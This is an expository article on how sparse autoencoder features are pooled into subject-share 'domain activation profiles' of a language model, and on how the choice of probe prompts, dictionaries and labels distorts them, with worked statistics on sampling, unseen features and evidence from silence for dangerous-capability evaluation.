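# How the choice of prompts shapes domain activation profiles in language models

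## What a domain activation profile is and how it is computed

A domain activation profile summarizes how a language model's internal activity is divided among subjects while the model processes a set of texts. One entry gives the share of the activity that belongs to biology, another the share that belongs to chemistry, and so on for each subject on the researcher's list. Researchers compute these shares from the model's internal calculations, not from its written answers.

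Such a profile can help safety evaluators test whether a new model is stronger than its predecessor in a hazardous subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Evaluators ordinarily ask both models questions and grade the answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, produces a behavioural profile of this kind, covering a model's knowledge, the defences that keep misusers from reaching it, and the harm in the answers that get past those defences.

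However, a model's answers can mislead, because it may refuse or a badly put question may fail to bring out what it knows. An evaluator with "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its replies, can look for the subject there too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists inspecting activations among the things that such access makes possible. Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more recent reason for looking inside. *Interpretability team priorities update* warned that as models grow more capable, more of their reasoning may happen without appearing in words, so people who read only the outputs would catch fewer problems. Anthropic has already tried internal measurements of this kind in the alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, though it ran its evaluations for dangerous capabilities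 as a separate set of tests. Using a model's internals to measure its strength in a subject goes beyond what that assessment did.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that every layer recalculates. These numbers are activations, the values that units inside the model take as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the text.

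A single neuron, one position in one layer, is a poor unit for a subject profile because it often activates in several unrelated contexts and so cannot be assigned to one subject. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) considered the hypothesis that this happens because a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons. It could do so by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. To recover the directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

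The calculation has three parts. Let $x$ be the list of activations on one token. The encoder turns it into one score for each of $M$ directions, where $M$ is much larger than the length of $x$:

$$u = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. In the rule that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used for Google's Gemma 3 models, each direction $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

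$$f_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } f_i = 0$$

The decoder rebuilds the original activations from the scores that survive:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned parameters and $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction. Training moves $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while keeping the number of nonzero scores low. Each direction is called a feature, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. A feature is active on a token when its score $f_i$ is above zero.

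Another sparsity rule, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead set negative scores to zero and add a training penalty on the total size of the remaining scores. Their largest dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active per token on average.

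An autoencoder could double the length of a direction $d_i$, halve the matching $f_i$, and rebuild exactly the same activations. A sum of raw scores $f_i$ would therefore depend on the lengths that training happened to produce. Templeton and colleagues put all features on one scale by multiplying $f_i$ by the length of $d_i$ and treating the product as the feature's activation. McDougall and colleagues instead hold every direction to length one throughout training.

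### From prompts to a profile

The researcher first chooses the probe corpus, the prompts or texts to run through the model, such as exam questions, chat messages, encyclopaedia articles or research abstracts. As the model processes each one, software records the activations at a chosen layer and passes them through the sparse autoencoder. The output is a table with a value for every feature on every token.

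Pooling reduces this table to one value per feature and text. Suppose that a feature for viruses takes the values 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the five tokens of a short sentence. The maximum is 8, the sum is 10, the mean is 2, the value on the last token is 2, and the feature is active on 40% of the tokens. All five are legitimate summaries, and researchers use all of them:

- *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) computes the maximum, to capture whether a feature appears strongly anywhere in a passage, and also the share of active tokens, to capture how widely it appears.
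- *Latent Terms* (2026), which concerns document search, uses the sum so that repeated weak activations still count.
- Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, takes the last token only.

The mean over tokens suits a profile because it gives a text of a thousand tokens no more weight than a text of ten. However, one decisive mention in a long document barely changes that document's mean.

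The next step is to assign each feature a subject, since training produces only a numbered direction with no name. This usually takes two stages. In the first, researchers give a language model passages on which the feature is active and have it write a short description. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses ten randomly chosen passages where the feature is active and ten where it is not. Karne uses existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, where the labelling model works from the passages on which each feature is most active. Cunningham and colleagues also test each description by having a language model use it alone to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activations.

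The second stage is to sort the descriptions into domains, most simply by keyword matching. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses this method to sort descriptions into categories such as punctuation, grammar and sentence structure, and puts those that match several categories in a "mixed" class. A subject profile also needs a mixed class, since a feature for protein chemistry belongs as much to chemistry as to biology.

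What remains is addition and division. Write $\bar{a}_i(P)$ for the mean activation of feature $i$ on the probe corpus $P$, first over the tokens of each text and then over the texts, and $F_d$ for the set of features that carry the label of domain $d$. The domain concentration is

$$C_d(P) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F_d} \bar{a}_i(P)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bar{a}_i(P)}$$

and the profile is the list of these values for all domains. Take an invented case in which the biology features have mean activations that add up to 3, the chemistry features to 1, the code features to 1, and everything else, grammar and punctuation included, to 5. Biology then has a concentration of 0.3. A researcher who leaves the "everything else" class out of the denominator gets 0.6 from the same measurements. And because the result is a share, it can move while biology stands still: if the activity of the "everything else" features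 fell from 5 to 1, the concentration of biology would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 although no biology feature had changed.

Published work reports similar quantities under various names. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have a quirk, such as one about Italian food or military submarines. It reports an "activation mass fraction" for the features related to the quirk, measured separately on generic prompts and on prompts meant to trigger it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses languages as labels. It scores each language by counting that language's active features and summing over all layers and tokens, then identifies the text's language by the highest score. The score ignores how strongly features activate and is not divided by a total, so it ranks languages within one text but does not give their shares.

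### When the texts carry the labels

Another calculation goes under similar names and answers a different question. It needs no labelled features and no sparse autoencoder, though it works with features too. The researcher sorts the texts into domains in advance, runs each pile through the model, and asks of every single unit which pile moves it most. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, define it for neurons. Let $M(d,n)$ be the mean activation of neuron $n$ over the tokens and texts of domain $d$, with minus signs dropped because a neuron's value can be negative. The neuron's selectivity for domain $d$ is

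$$\sigma(d,n) = \frac{M(d,n)}{\sum_{d'} M(d',n)}$$

where the sum runs over all the domains in the comparison. (Their version adds a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero.) With four domains, a neuron without any preference has a selectivity of 0.25 for each, and a neuron that responds to one domain alone has a selectivity of 1 for that one.

Domain concentration describes the whole model on one corpus, while unit selectivity describes one neuron or feature across several corpora. Because selectivity is a ratio, a weakly active neuron can score as high as a strongly active one. To describe a whole model using selectivity, a researcher has to count the units that score above some threshold. Armstrong and colleagues count those above 0.60, after removing the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across all domains.

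In unit selectivity, the corpus also defines the domain. "Biology" means only the average of the texts in the biology set. If a neuron has a mean activation of 6 on biology texts, 2 on chemistry, 1 on law and 1 on code, its selectivity for biology is 0.6. If the researcher adds a set of medical texts on which the neuron also averages 6, its selectivity for biology drops to 0.375, even though the model and the biology texts haven't changed. Replacing molecular genetics texts with field guides to birds in the biology set could also change the selectivity.

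### Three bodies of text

For domain concentration the probe corpus is only the most visible of three bodies of text that shape the result.

The text used to train a dictionary determines which features it contains. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the kind of text Google used to train Gemma 3, then adjusted them for the chat versions of the models with user prompts from public datasets and the models' own replies. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training dictionaries on text from a single subject, in its case medicine. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained their autoencoders on extra biology text to get finer biology features for detecting prompts about biological weapons. Any of these choices can change the number of biology features available to add up, and a dictionary may have no feature for a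 concept the model represents.

Each feature's label depends on the labelling texts. These are often, but not always, sampled from the corpus used to train the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues, for example, illustrate each feature with the twenty passages of that corpus on which it is most active. A label that fits those passages may fit other text less well. Labels can also be missing. Jiang and colleagues worked with a public dictionary of 65,536 features and found descriptions for 61,521 of them. They give as a possible reason that the company Goodfire, which made the dictionary, had removed many harmful features. Those would be the features of interest in a profile of hazardous subjects.

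The probe corpus determines which of the named features become active and how strongly. Its format also has to match that of the texts used to train the model and the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues advise that if the model's training text marked human and assistant turns, the probe corpus and the autoencoder's training texts should mark them too.

### What the profile describes

An evaluator comparing an old model with a new one needs to use the same prompts for both, because different prompts alone may make the profiles differ. If each model has its own dictionary, a feature in one may also have no counterpart in the other. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes two ways to address this for successive versions of a model. Researchers can retrain the dictionary on each version while keeping the feature numbering aligned, and track a feature's activation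 on a fixed dataset, or they can train one shared dictionary on both versions at once. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on changes in internal representations during training and, just before it, one on the datasets for the evaluation.

Jiang and colleagues use almost the same calculation to describe texts instead of models. They run texts, including some written by other models, through one fixed "reader" model and take the maximum activation of each feature. Because the model is fixed, differences between the profiles describe the corpora. Comparing profiles from different models shows how the models differ on a given set of prompts, provided the prompts and the dictionary are fixed. A single profile, from one model on one corpus, mixes the two influences, and the central question is which part comes from the model and which from the prompts.

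To an evaluator, a low share for pathogen biology could mean that the model has little knowledge of the subject, or that the prompts did not elicit the knowledge it has. A high share is also ambiguous, because a prompt full of virology will activate virology features even in a model that only recognises the vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of features for dangerous content, since knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying. A later version of their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), treats when such features activate as the more interesting question.

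## The mathematics of measuring on a sample of prompts

The effect of the prompts on a profile follows from the formula for domain concentration, because its numerator and its denominator are both averages over the probe corpus. Suppose a researcher takes a fraction $w$ of the texts from one source and the rest from another. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the mean activation of the biology features on the two sources, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the mean activation of all features. The concentration of biology on the mixed corpus is

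$$C = \frac{w A_1 + (1-w) A_2}{w T_1 + (1-w) T_2}$$

and it changes with $w$ even if the model does not.

In an invented model, biology features carry 1 of every 20 units of activation on encyclopaedia text and 12 of every 20 on laboratory questions. On a corpus of 95% encyclopaedia text and 5% laboratory questions, biology averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.55 units out of 20, a concentration of 7.75%. On an even mixture it averages 6.5 units out of 20, or 32.5%. With the same model, dictionary and labels, a researcher can produce any value from 5% to 60% by changing the mixture.

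A difference in mixture can also hide a real change. Suppose that in a newer model the biology features carry 2 of 20 units on encyclopaedia text and 14 of 20 on laboratory questions, both more than in the older model. The newer model's concentration on the 95/5 corpus is 13%, which looks like a steep decline from the older model's 32.5% on the even mixture.

The mixture can change even when the texts stay the same, because it depends on whether each text or each token counts equally. If a corpus has equal numbers of 950-token encyclopaedia articles and 50-token laboratory questions, the mixture is 50/50 when counted by text and 95/5 when counted by token. Counting by token changes the result from 32.5% to 7.75% with the same measurements.

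Using identical prompts and identical weights for both models removes these problems, but the combined share can still mislead if the models differ in total activation. Suppose that in a third model biology carries 1.2 of 20 units on encyclopaedia text (6%) and 6.5 of 10 units on laboratory questions (65%). Both shares are higher than the first model's 5% and 60%. Yet on the even mixture the third model averages 3.85 units out of 15, or 25.7%, against 32.5% for the first. Its laboratory questions produce half as much total activation as its encyclopaedia text, so they count for less in the combined share. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and a researcher can avoid it by reporting each source separately.

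### Other activity and text length

Because concentration is a share, the format of the prompts can lower it even when the biology features contribute the same amount. Biology contributes 12 of the 20 units on the laboratory questions, or 60%. If the researcher adds an instruction to answer in a formatted table, and features for tables and instructions contribute 10 more units, biology's share drops to 12 of 30, or 40%. The raw sum for biology stays at 12, so any report should include it alongside the share. In a dictionary that keeps only the $k$ largest scores on each token, even the raw sum can fall, because a strong formatting feature can replace a weak biology feature.

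Averaging over tokens dilutes a brief mention more in a longer text. Suppose a feature takes the value 8 on two tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 16/400 = 0.04 over 400 tokens and 16/20 = 0.8 over 20 tokens. If all features together average 20 units per token, the feature's share of total activation is 0.2% in the long text and 4% in the short one. The maximum is 8 and the sum is 16 in both texts, but these measures tend to be higher in longer texts because more tokens give more chances for a stray activation. The simplest precaution is to compare texts of similar length.

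### Silence and the rule of three

These effects change the size of a share. A harder problem arises when a feature is silent, meaning it is active on no text in the corpus.

Researchers who build dictionaries often treat a feature's failure to activate as a defect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, counts a feature as "dead" if it never activates on the evaluation set, and treats such features as wasted capacity. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for the model Llama 3.1 8B, uses "inactive" for features that do not activate once in 100,000 tokens. It describes a proportion of about 10% as satisfactory, and notes that inactive features include extremely rare ones as well as possible training failures.

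Both definitions depend on the texts, so a frequency describes only the corpus on which it was measured. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, reports frequencies over 100 million tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. A rare feature can also have an accurate description. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, one half of the muscle beneath the lungs. The feature was active on only 159 of 500,000 training samples, about 0.03%, yet its description predicted where it would activate with a score of 0.97 out of 1. If 1,000 of those samples were drawn at random, there is about a 73% chance that the feature would not activate on any of them.

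Silence does put an upper limit on how often a feature activates. If it activates on a fraction $p$ of prompts, then $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% limit

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies the exact expression to small clinical trials with no recorded cases of a side effect. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

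If a feature doesn't activate on any of 3,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its activation rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no activations. The true rate may still be far below the limit. A feature that activates on one prompt in 100,000 will not appear in about 97% of samples of 3,000 prompts, since $0.99999^{3000} \approx 0.97$. A researcher would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it activate at least once. A subject may consist of many such features. If a dictionary has 1,000 virology features with this rate, a sample of 3,000 prompts will miss about 970 of them on average.

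The limit also applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a laboratory question, and a feature activates on one in ten of those and on nothing else. Its overall rate is one in 10,000, so a sample of 3,000 prompts from the general mixture has a 74% chance of missing it. A sample of 100 laboratory questions has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing it. Choosing prompts close to the subject can therefore do far more to detect such a feature than enlarging the corpus.

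*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients in one age group. Likewise, if 150 of the 3,000 prompts in a probe corpus concern virology, the limit for virology prompts is 3/150, or 2%, which is twenty times the 0.1% limit for the whole corpus. The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. Three thousand questions generated from 30 templates may carry little more information than 30 questions.

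### Estimating what the sample missed

The rule of three applies to a single feature that the researcher has named in advance, and does not estimate how much of the subject a sample has missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, and gives Shakespeare's vocabulary as an example. The statisticians Efron and Thisted treated his known writings as a sample of the words he knew, and found the word counts consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 more words that he did not use in them.

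Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define the missing mass as the total probability of all the items that a sample did not contain. If item $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected missing mass after $n$ independent draws is $\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$. Nobody can calculate this sum directly, since the probabilities are unknown. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma cipher, replaces it with a count:

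$$\text{estimated missing mass} = \frac{\text{number of items seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Suppose a researcher runs 100 independent biology questions and records the most active biology feature on each. Two common features account for 41 and 42 of the questions. One feature appears three times, three features appear twice, and eight appear once. The estimate is 8/100, so there is about an 8% chance that the next question will have a top feature not seen in the sample. This does not give the number of missing features, since 80 features with a chance of 0.1% each would make up 8%, and so would 8,000 features with a chance of 0.001% each.

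*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why the count works. We can remove each of the 100 observations in turn and treat it as a new prompt. The removed observation is a discovery if the remaining 99 do not contain its feature. This gives exactly eight discoveries, one for each feature that appeared once.

The estimate becomes accurate with enough independent draws, and the theorem in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) holds even with infinitely many kinds of item. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/$n$ and 0.617/$n$ for $n$ draws. Taking the square root gives a typical error of up to about 8 percentage points for 100 draws. That is as large as the estimate in the example, so 100 draws are too few. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is at most about 0.8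 points.

A small absolute error can still be a large relative one. An estimate with an error of 0.8 percentage points is useless to an evaluator who wants to know whether the missing mass is 0.01% or 0.001%. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can achieve relative accuracy for every possible distribution. The researcher therefore has to assume something about how the rare items are distributed.

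### Why tokens are a poor unit of counting

Counting tokens instead of prompts makes the sample much larger but undermines the Good-Turing estimate, because neighbouring tokens in a text usually concern the same thing. If a rare virus feature is active on ten tokens of the only paragraph about viruses, its count is 10 instead of 1, so it adds nothing to the estimated missing mass even though the sample nearly missed it.

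Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can be, using a sequence that usually repeats its last item and only with a small probability $p$ picks the next one at random from a very long list of equally likely items. If $p$ is 10%, the estimate averages at most 10%, because an item can be unique in the sample only if it differs from its neighbour, while under their conditions the true missing mass averages at least 75%. The error does not shrink as the sequence gets longer, provided the list stays much longer than the sequence.

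They leave out a window of neighbours along with each observation. All ten virus tokens then count as discoveries, provided the feature appears nowhere outside the window. The accuracy of this corrected estimate depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of observations divided by the mixing time. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the sequence's current state barely depends on its earlier state. A body of text with 100,000 tokens and a mixing time of 500 has an effective sample size of about 200. For a profile, the easier solution is to record one result per prompt and choose largely unrelated prompts.

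### Unseen knowledge in language models

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what it has written. Their method, KnowSum, uses the model's answers instead of its activations. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia and the Human Disease Ontology, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared.

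To predict the number of new items in a further sample $t$ times as large as the first, they used a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method. Let $n_s$ be the number of items that appeared exactly $s$ times. The prediction is

$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s \, \Pr\!\left[\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right]$$

where the last factor is the probability of at least $s$ successes in $k$ trials with a success chance of $1/(t+1)$.

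Without that factor, the prediction for a second sample as large as the first ($t = 1$) is $n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - \dots$. The earlier example of 100 biology questions gives 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 new features, since the terms for the two common features cancel. For a sample 100 times as large, the weights would be 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, and seeing one item three times instead of twice would change the prediction by about a million. With $k = 6$, the extra factor reduces these weights to about 6, −14 and 19.

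The results for some of the models when Li and colleagues counted only items with "theorem" in their name were as follows.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because a larger share of its theorems appeared only once or twice. The gap between the number listed and the estimated total can be much wider for human diseases. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564 diseases, or 23%.

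Li and colleagues report that models typically express 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but some of their results fall outside that range. Seven of the nine models listed more than half of the theorems they were estimated to know, while in a biomedical question-answering task the share was around 11%.

There are stronger reasons to be cautious about the totals. The researchers tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close, but the tests covered samples only up to three times as large as the observed one, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. The totals also depend on the prompt, since clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of items seen and the estimate. The method estimates 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,194 for the much smaller Mistral 7B, which is hard to believe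 as a measure of their knowledge. Claude probably kept repeating the same famous theorems when asked for a list, and might still have answered a direct question about an obscure one correctly. The method therefore estimates what a model would eventually list when asked in one particular way, which is less than everything it has learned. It also counts names, and the researchers acknowledge that naming a theorem differs from understanding it.

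### From silence to a probability of absence

All of these estimates concern what would appear if the researcher kept sampling in the same way, but an evaluator wants to know whether the model has the knowledge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects ask how many patients took part and how thorough the detection methods were. Model evaluators also need to know how thorough their detection methods were, and Bayes' rule shows why.

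Let $\pi$ be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the model has the knowledge. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the test gives a signal when the knowledge is present. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the probability of a signal when it is absent. After a silent test, the probability that the model has the knowledge anyway is

$$P(\text{knowledge} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

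With a prior of 50% and no false alarms, if a test that detects knowledge 30% of the time comes back negative, the probability that the model has the knowledge is still 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If the test detects knowledge 95% of the time, that probability falls to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. The table adds two more detection rates and a prior of 90%, which may be more realistic for a large model trained on much of the scientific literature.

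| Detection rate | Left after silence, 50% prior | Left after silence, 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

False alarms also matter, because vocabulary alone can activate a feature. If the test gives a signal 30% of the time whether or not the knowledge is present, the absence of a signal doesn't change the probability that the knowledge is present. But if the detection rate is 95%, a false-alarm rate of 20% only raises the probability that the knowledge is present despite no signal from 5% to 6%.

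Repeating a weak test helps less when the tests can fail for a shared reason. If ten independent tests each detect knowledge 30% of the time, they all miss it with probability $0.7^{10}$, about 3%, so ten negative results would be strong evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the dictionary has no feature for the subject. Then the probability of missing the knowledge is at least 20% however many prompts the researcher adds, and negative results can never lower the probability that the model has the knowledge from 50% to below about 17%. More prompts reduce the effect of an unlucky sample, but a missing feature, a wrong label or a format that the model handles poorly calls for a different test.

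A claim that a model lacks some knowledge needs a measured detection rate. Evaluators can measure this rate by running positive controls, cases where they already know the model has the knowledge, through the same prompts, dictionary and labels, and counting how often a signal appears. Experiments on feature sensitivity, which reword a text and check whether the same features stay active, measure one component of this rate.

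The rule of three also determines how many controls are needed. If a test detects all of 60 independent controls, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/60, or 5%. Detecting ten out of ten is much weaker evidence, because a test with a 25% miss rate would do that about 6% of the time. The controls must also resemble the knowledge the test is meant to detect. A test that finds high-school genetics every time may often miss an obscure laboratory technique, especially if the developer trained the model to refuse questions about that technique.

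Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that prompting and fine-tuning can reveal a capability but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one. They list proving absence without testing every possible input as an open problem. Under one definition they discuss, a model is capable of addition if any part of its internal computations can add, even if that part is never active. Under that definition, an inactive feature cannot show that the model lacks a capability. Positive controls do not overcome this objection, but they let an evaluator quantify the remaining uncertainty.

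### When silence is strong evidence

Whenever a test is more likely to give a signal with the knowledge than without it, a signal raises the probability that the knowledge is present, and silence lowers it. Even with the test that has a 30% detection rate, silence lowers an evaluator's estimate from 50% to 41%.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on coverage. *Missing data as data* compares a city in which 99% of residents report no burglary with one in which only 10% have been asked. If the reports are truthful, the near-complete survey is much better evidence that there were no burglaries. The number of possible prompts about biology is unlimited, so a researcher can never test nearly all of them.

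For a narrow subject, a researcher can come close to covering the whole subject. For example, an evaluator could ask about a particular property of each of the 118 known chemical elements, using several wordings and formats. If the same procedure had found nearly all of a comparable set of facts that the model was known to have, finding none of the answers for the elements would be strong evidence that the model did not know the property. Anwar and colleagues describe a way of stating such results in which researchers specify the set of inputs that a claim about a capability covers. Here, the claim would cover 118 elements and one property. Extending it to chemistry in general would require new prompts and new controls.

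## Experiments that change the text corpus and keep the model fixed

An early experiment found that one neuron can seem to represent different subjects depending on the texts a researcher runs through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and does not write replies. They kept the model fixed and ran 624,712 sentences through it from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most.

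The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what songs mean, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only the Quora questions would probably have called this a music neuron. Anyone who used that label in a profile would count the neuron's response to dated events in an encyclopaedia as activity about music.

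To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 47 of the 58 top-ten lists (81%) and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

A clear pattern was also poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. The researchers tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. These produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, about as often as single neurons did (20 of 25).

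### Why the labels changed

BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of this space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its coordinates. A neuron's top sentences in a corpus are the ones that lie furthest in one direction within that corpus's region. Its top sentences in two different corpora can therefore have little in common, like the easternmost towns of Portugal and Japan.

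BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest sentences are often near one another and share a subject, even when the neuron does not represent that subject. A few unusual sentences can also supply the evidence for many labels. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, removing these outliers did not stop the labels from changing.

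Some directions have a stable meaning only within one corpus. The researchers took 915 words and other tokens that were common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they sorted each corpus's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora, which is fewer than one in ten of the pairs that did so in any single corpus.

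Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce. A random ordering of five groups is steady about 1.7% of the time, so fewer than one pair in a million would pass by chance in four independent corpora. The words with the most stable relationships were mainly grammatical ones such as "can", "is" and "that". This may be partly because specialised words were too rare in some corpora to be tested.

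BERT is small and old by current standards, and Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features. They also relied on the sentences that produced a unit's most extreme activations, and researchers still use such sentences to label many features. Averaging over whole corpora avoids this problem, but the averages depend on the choice of corpora in another way.

### Academic subjects compared with languages

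In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues measured the selectivity of 939,008 neurons in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their measure of selectivity is the share of a neuron's activation that comes from one domain's texts. They made two comparisons with the same models.

| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, elementary science | English, Spanish, Chinese, computer code |
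| Texts | Exam questions without answer choices | Passages of 512 tokens |
| Amount | 1,017 questions in all | 96 passages per domain |
| Neurons above 60% selectivity | None | 0.65–1.14%, depending on the model |

With four domains, a neuron has to be 4.5 times as active on its preferred domain as on the average of the other three to reach a selectivity of 60%. No neuron came close when the researchers compared subjects. In every model, 99% of neurons had a selectivity of 38.8% or less, so they were less than twice as active on their preferred subject as on the average of the others.

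Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time. It can do this without highly selective neurons by adding up thousands of slight preferences that are each too weak to pass a threshold. An evaluator who counted only highly selective neurons would therefore report no biomedical neurons, even though the model's activations clearly distinguish biomedical questions from others. The 85% may overstate how well the activations separate subjects, because all the elementary science questions came from two datasets that supplied no other category. The classifier could have identified them by the style of those datasets.

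Armstrong and colleagues also switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain, and compared the harm with that from switching off the same number at random. For languages and code, nearly all the extra harm fell on the matching domain. For subjects, the average harm to the matching subject was at most 2.4 times the harm to the others. The researchers describe the subject results as flat, but a ratio of 2.4 could still reflect weak specialisation.

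A neuron's label depends on which corpora are compared, as the code neurons illustrate. Switching them off reduced accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. These neurons evidently contribute to mathematics as well as code, so some of them might not have been labeled as code neurons if the comparison had included a mathematics corpus.

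### Answer letters and other differences between the corpora

In a pilot, Armstrong and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice prompts that included the answer options. The final token's activations grouped by the letter the model was about to choose, not by the content of the question. A biology question and a law question could look alike if the model was about to answer C to both. The researchers then removed the options and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the question. They give no figures for the pilot, but the effect is worth checking for in any profile taken from the last token of a multiple-choice prompt.

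The main comparison, between subjects and languages, has a similar weakness because the two differ in more than the kind of domain. The subject texts are exam questions, while the language texts are much longer passages. The researchers measured damage to subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and damage to languages by how well the model predicted the text. The language corpora also differ in source, with English from Wikipedia, code from programming exercises, and Spanish and Chinese from a translation dataset. A neuron that seems to respond more strongly to Spanish may partly be responding to the kind of text in that dataset.

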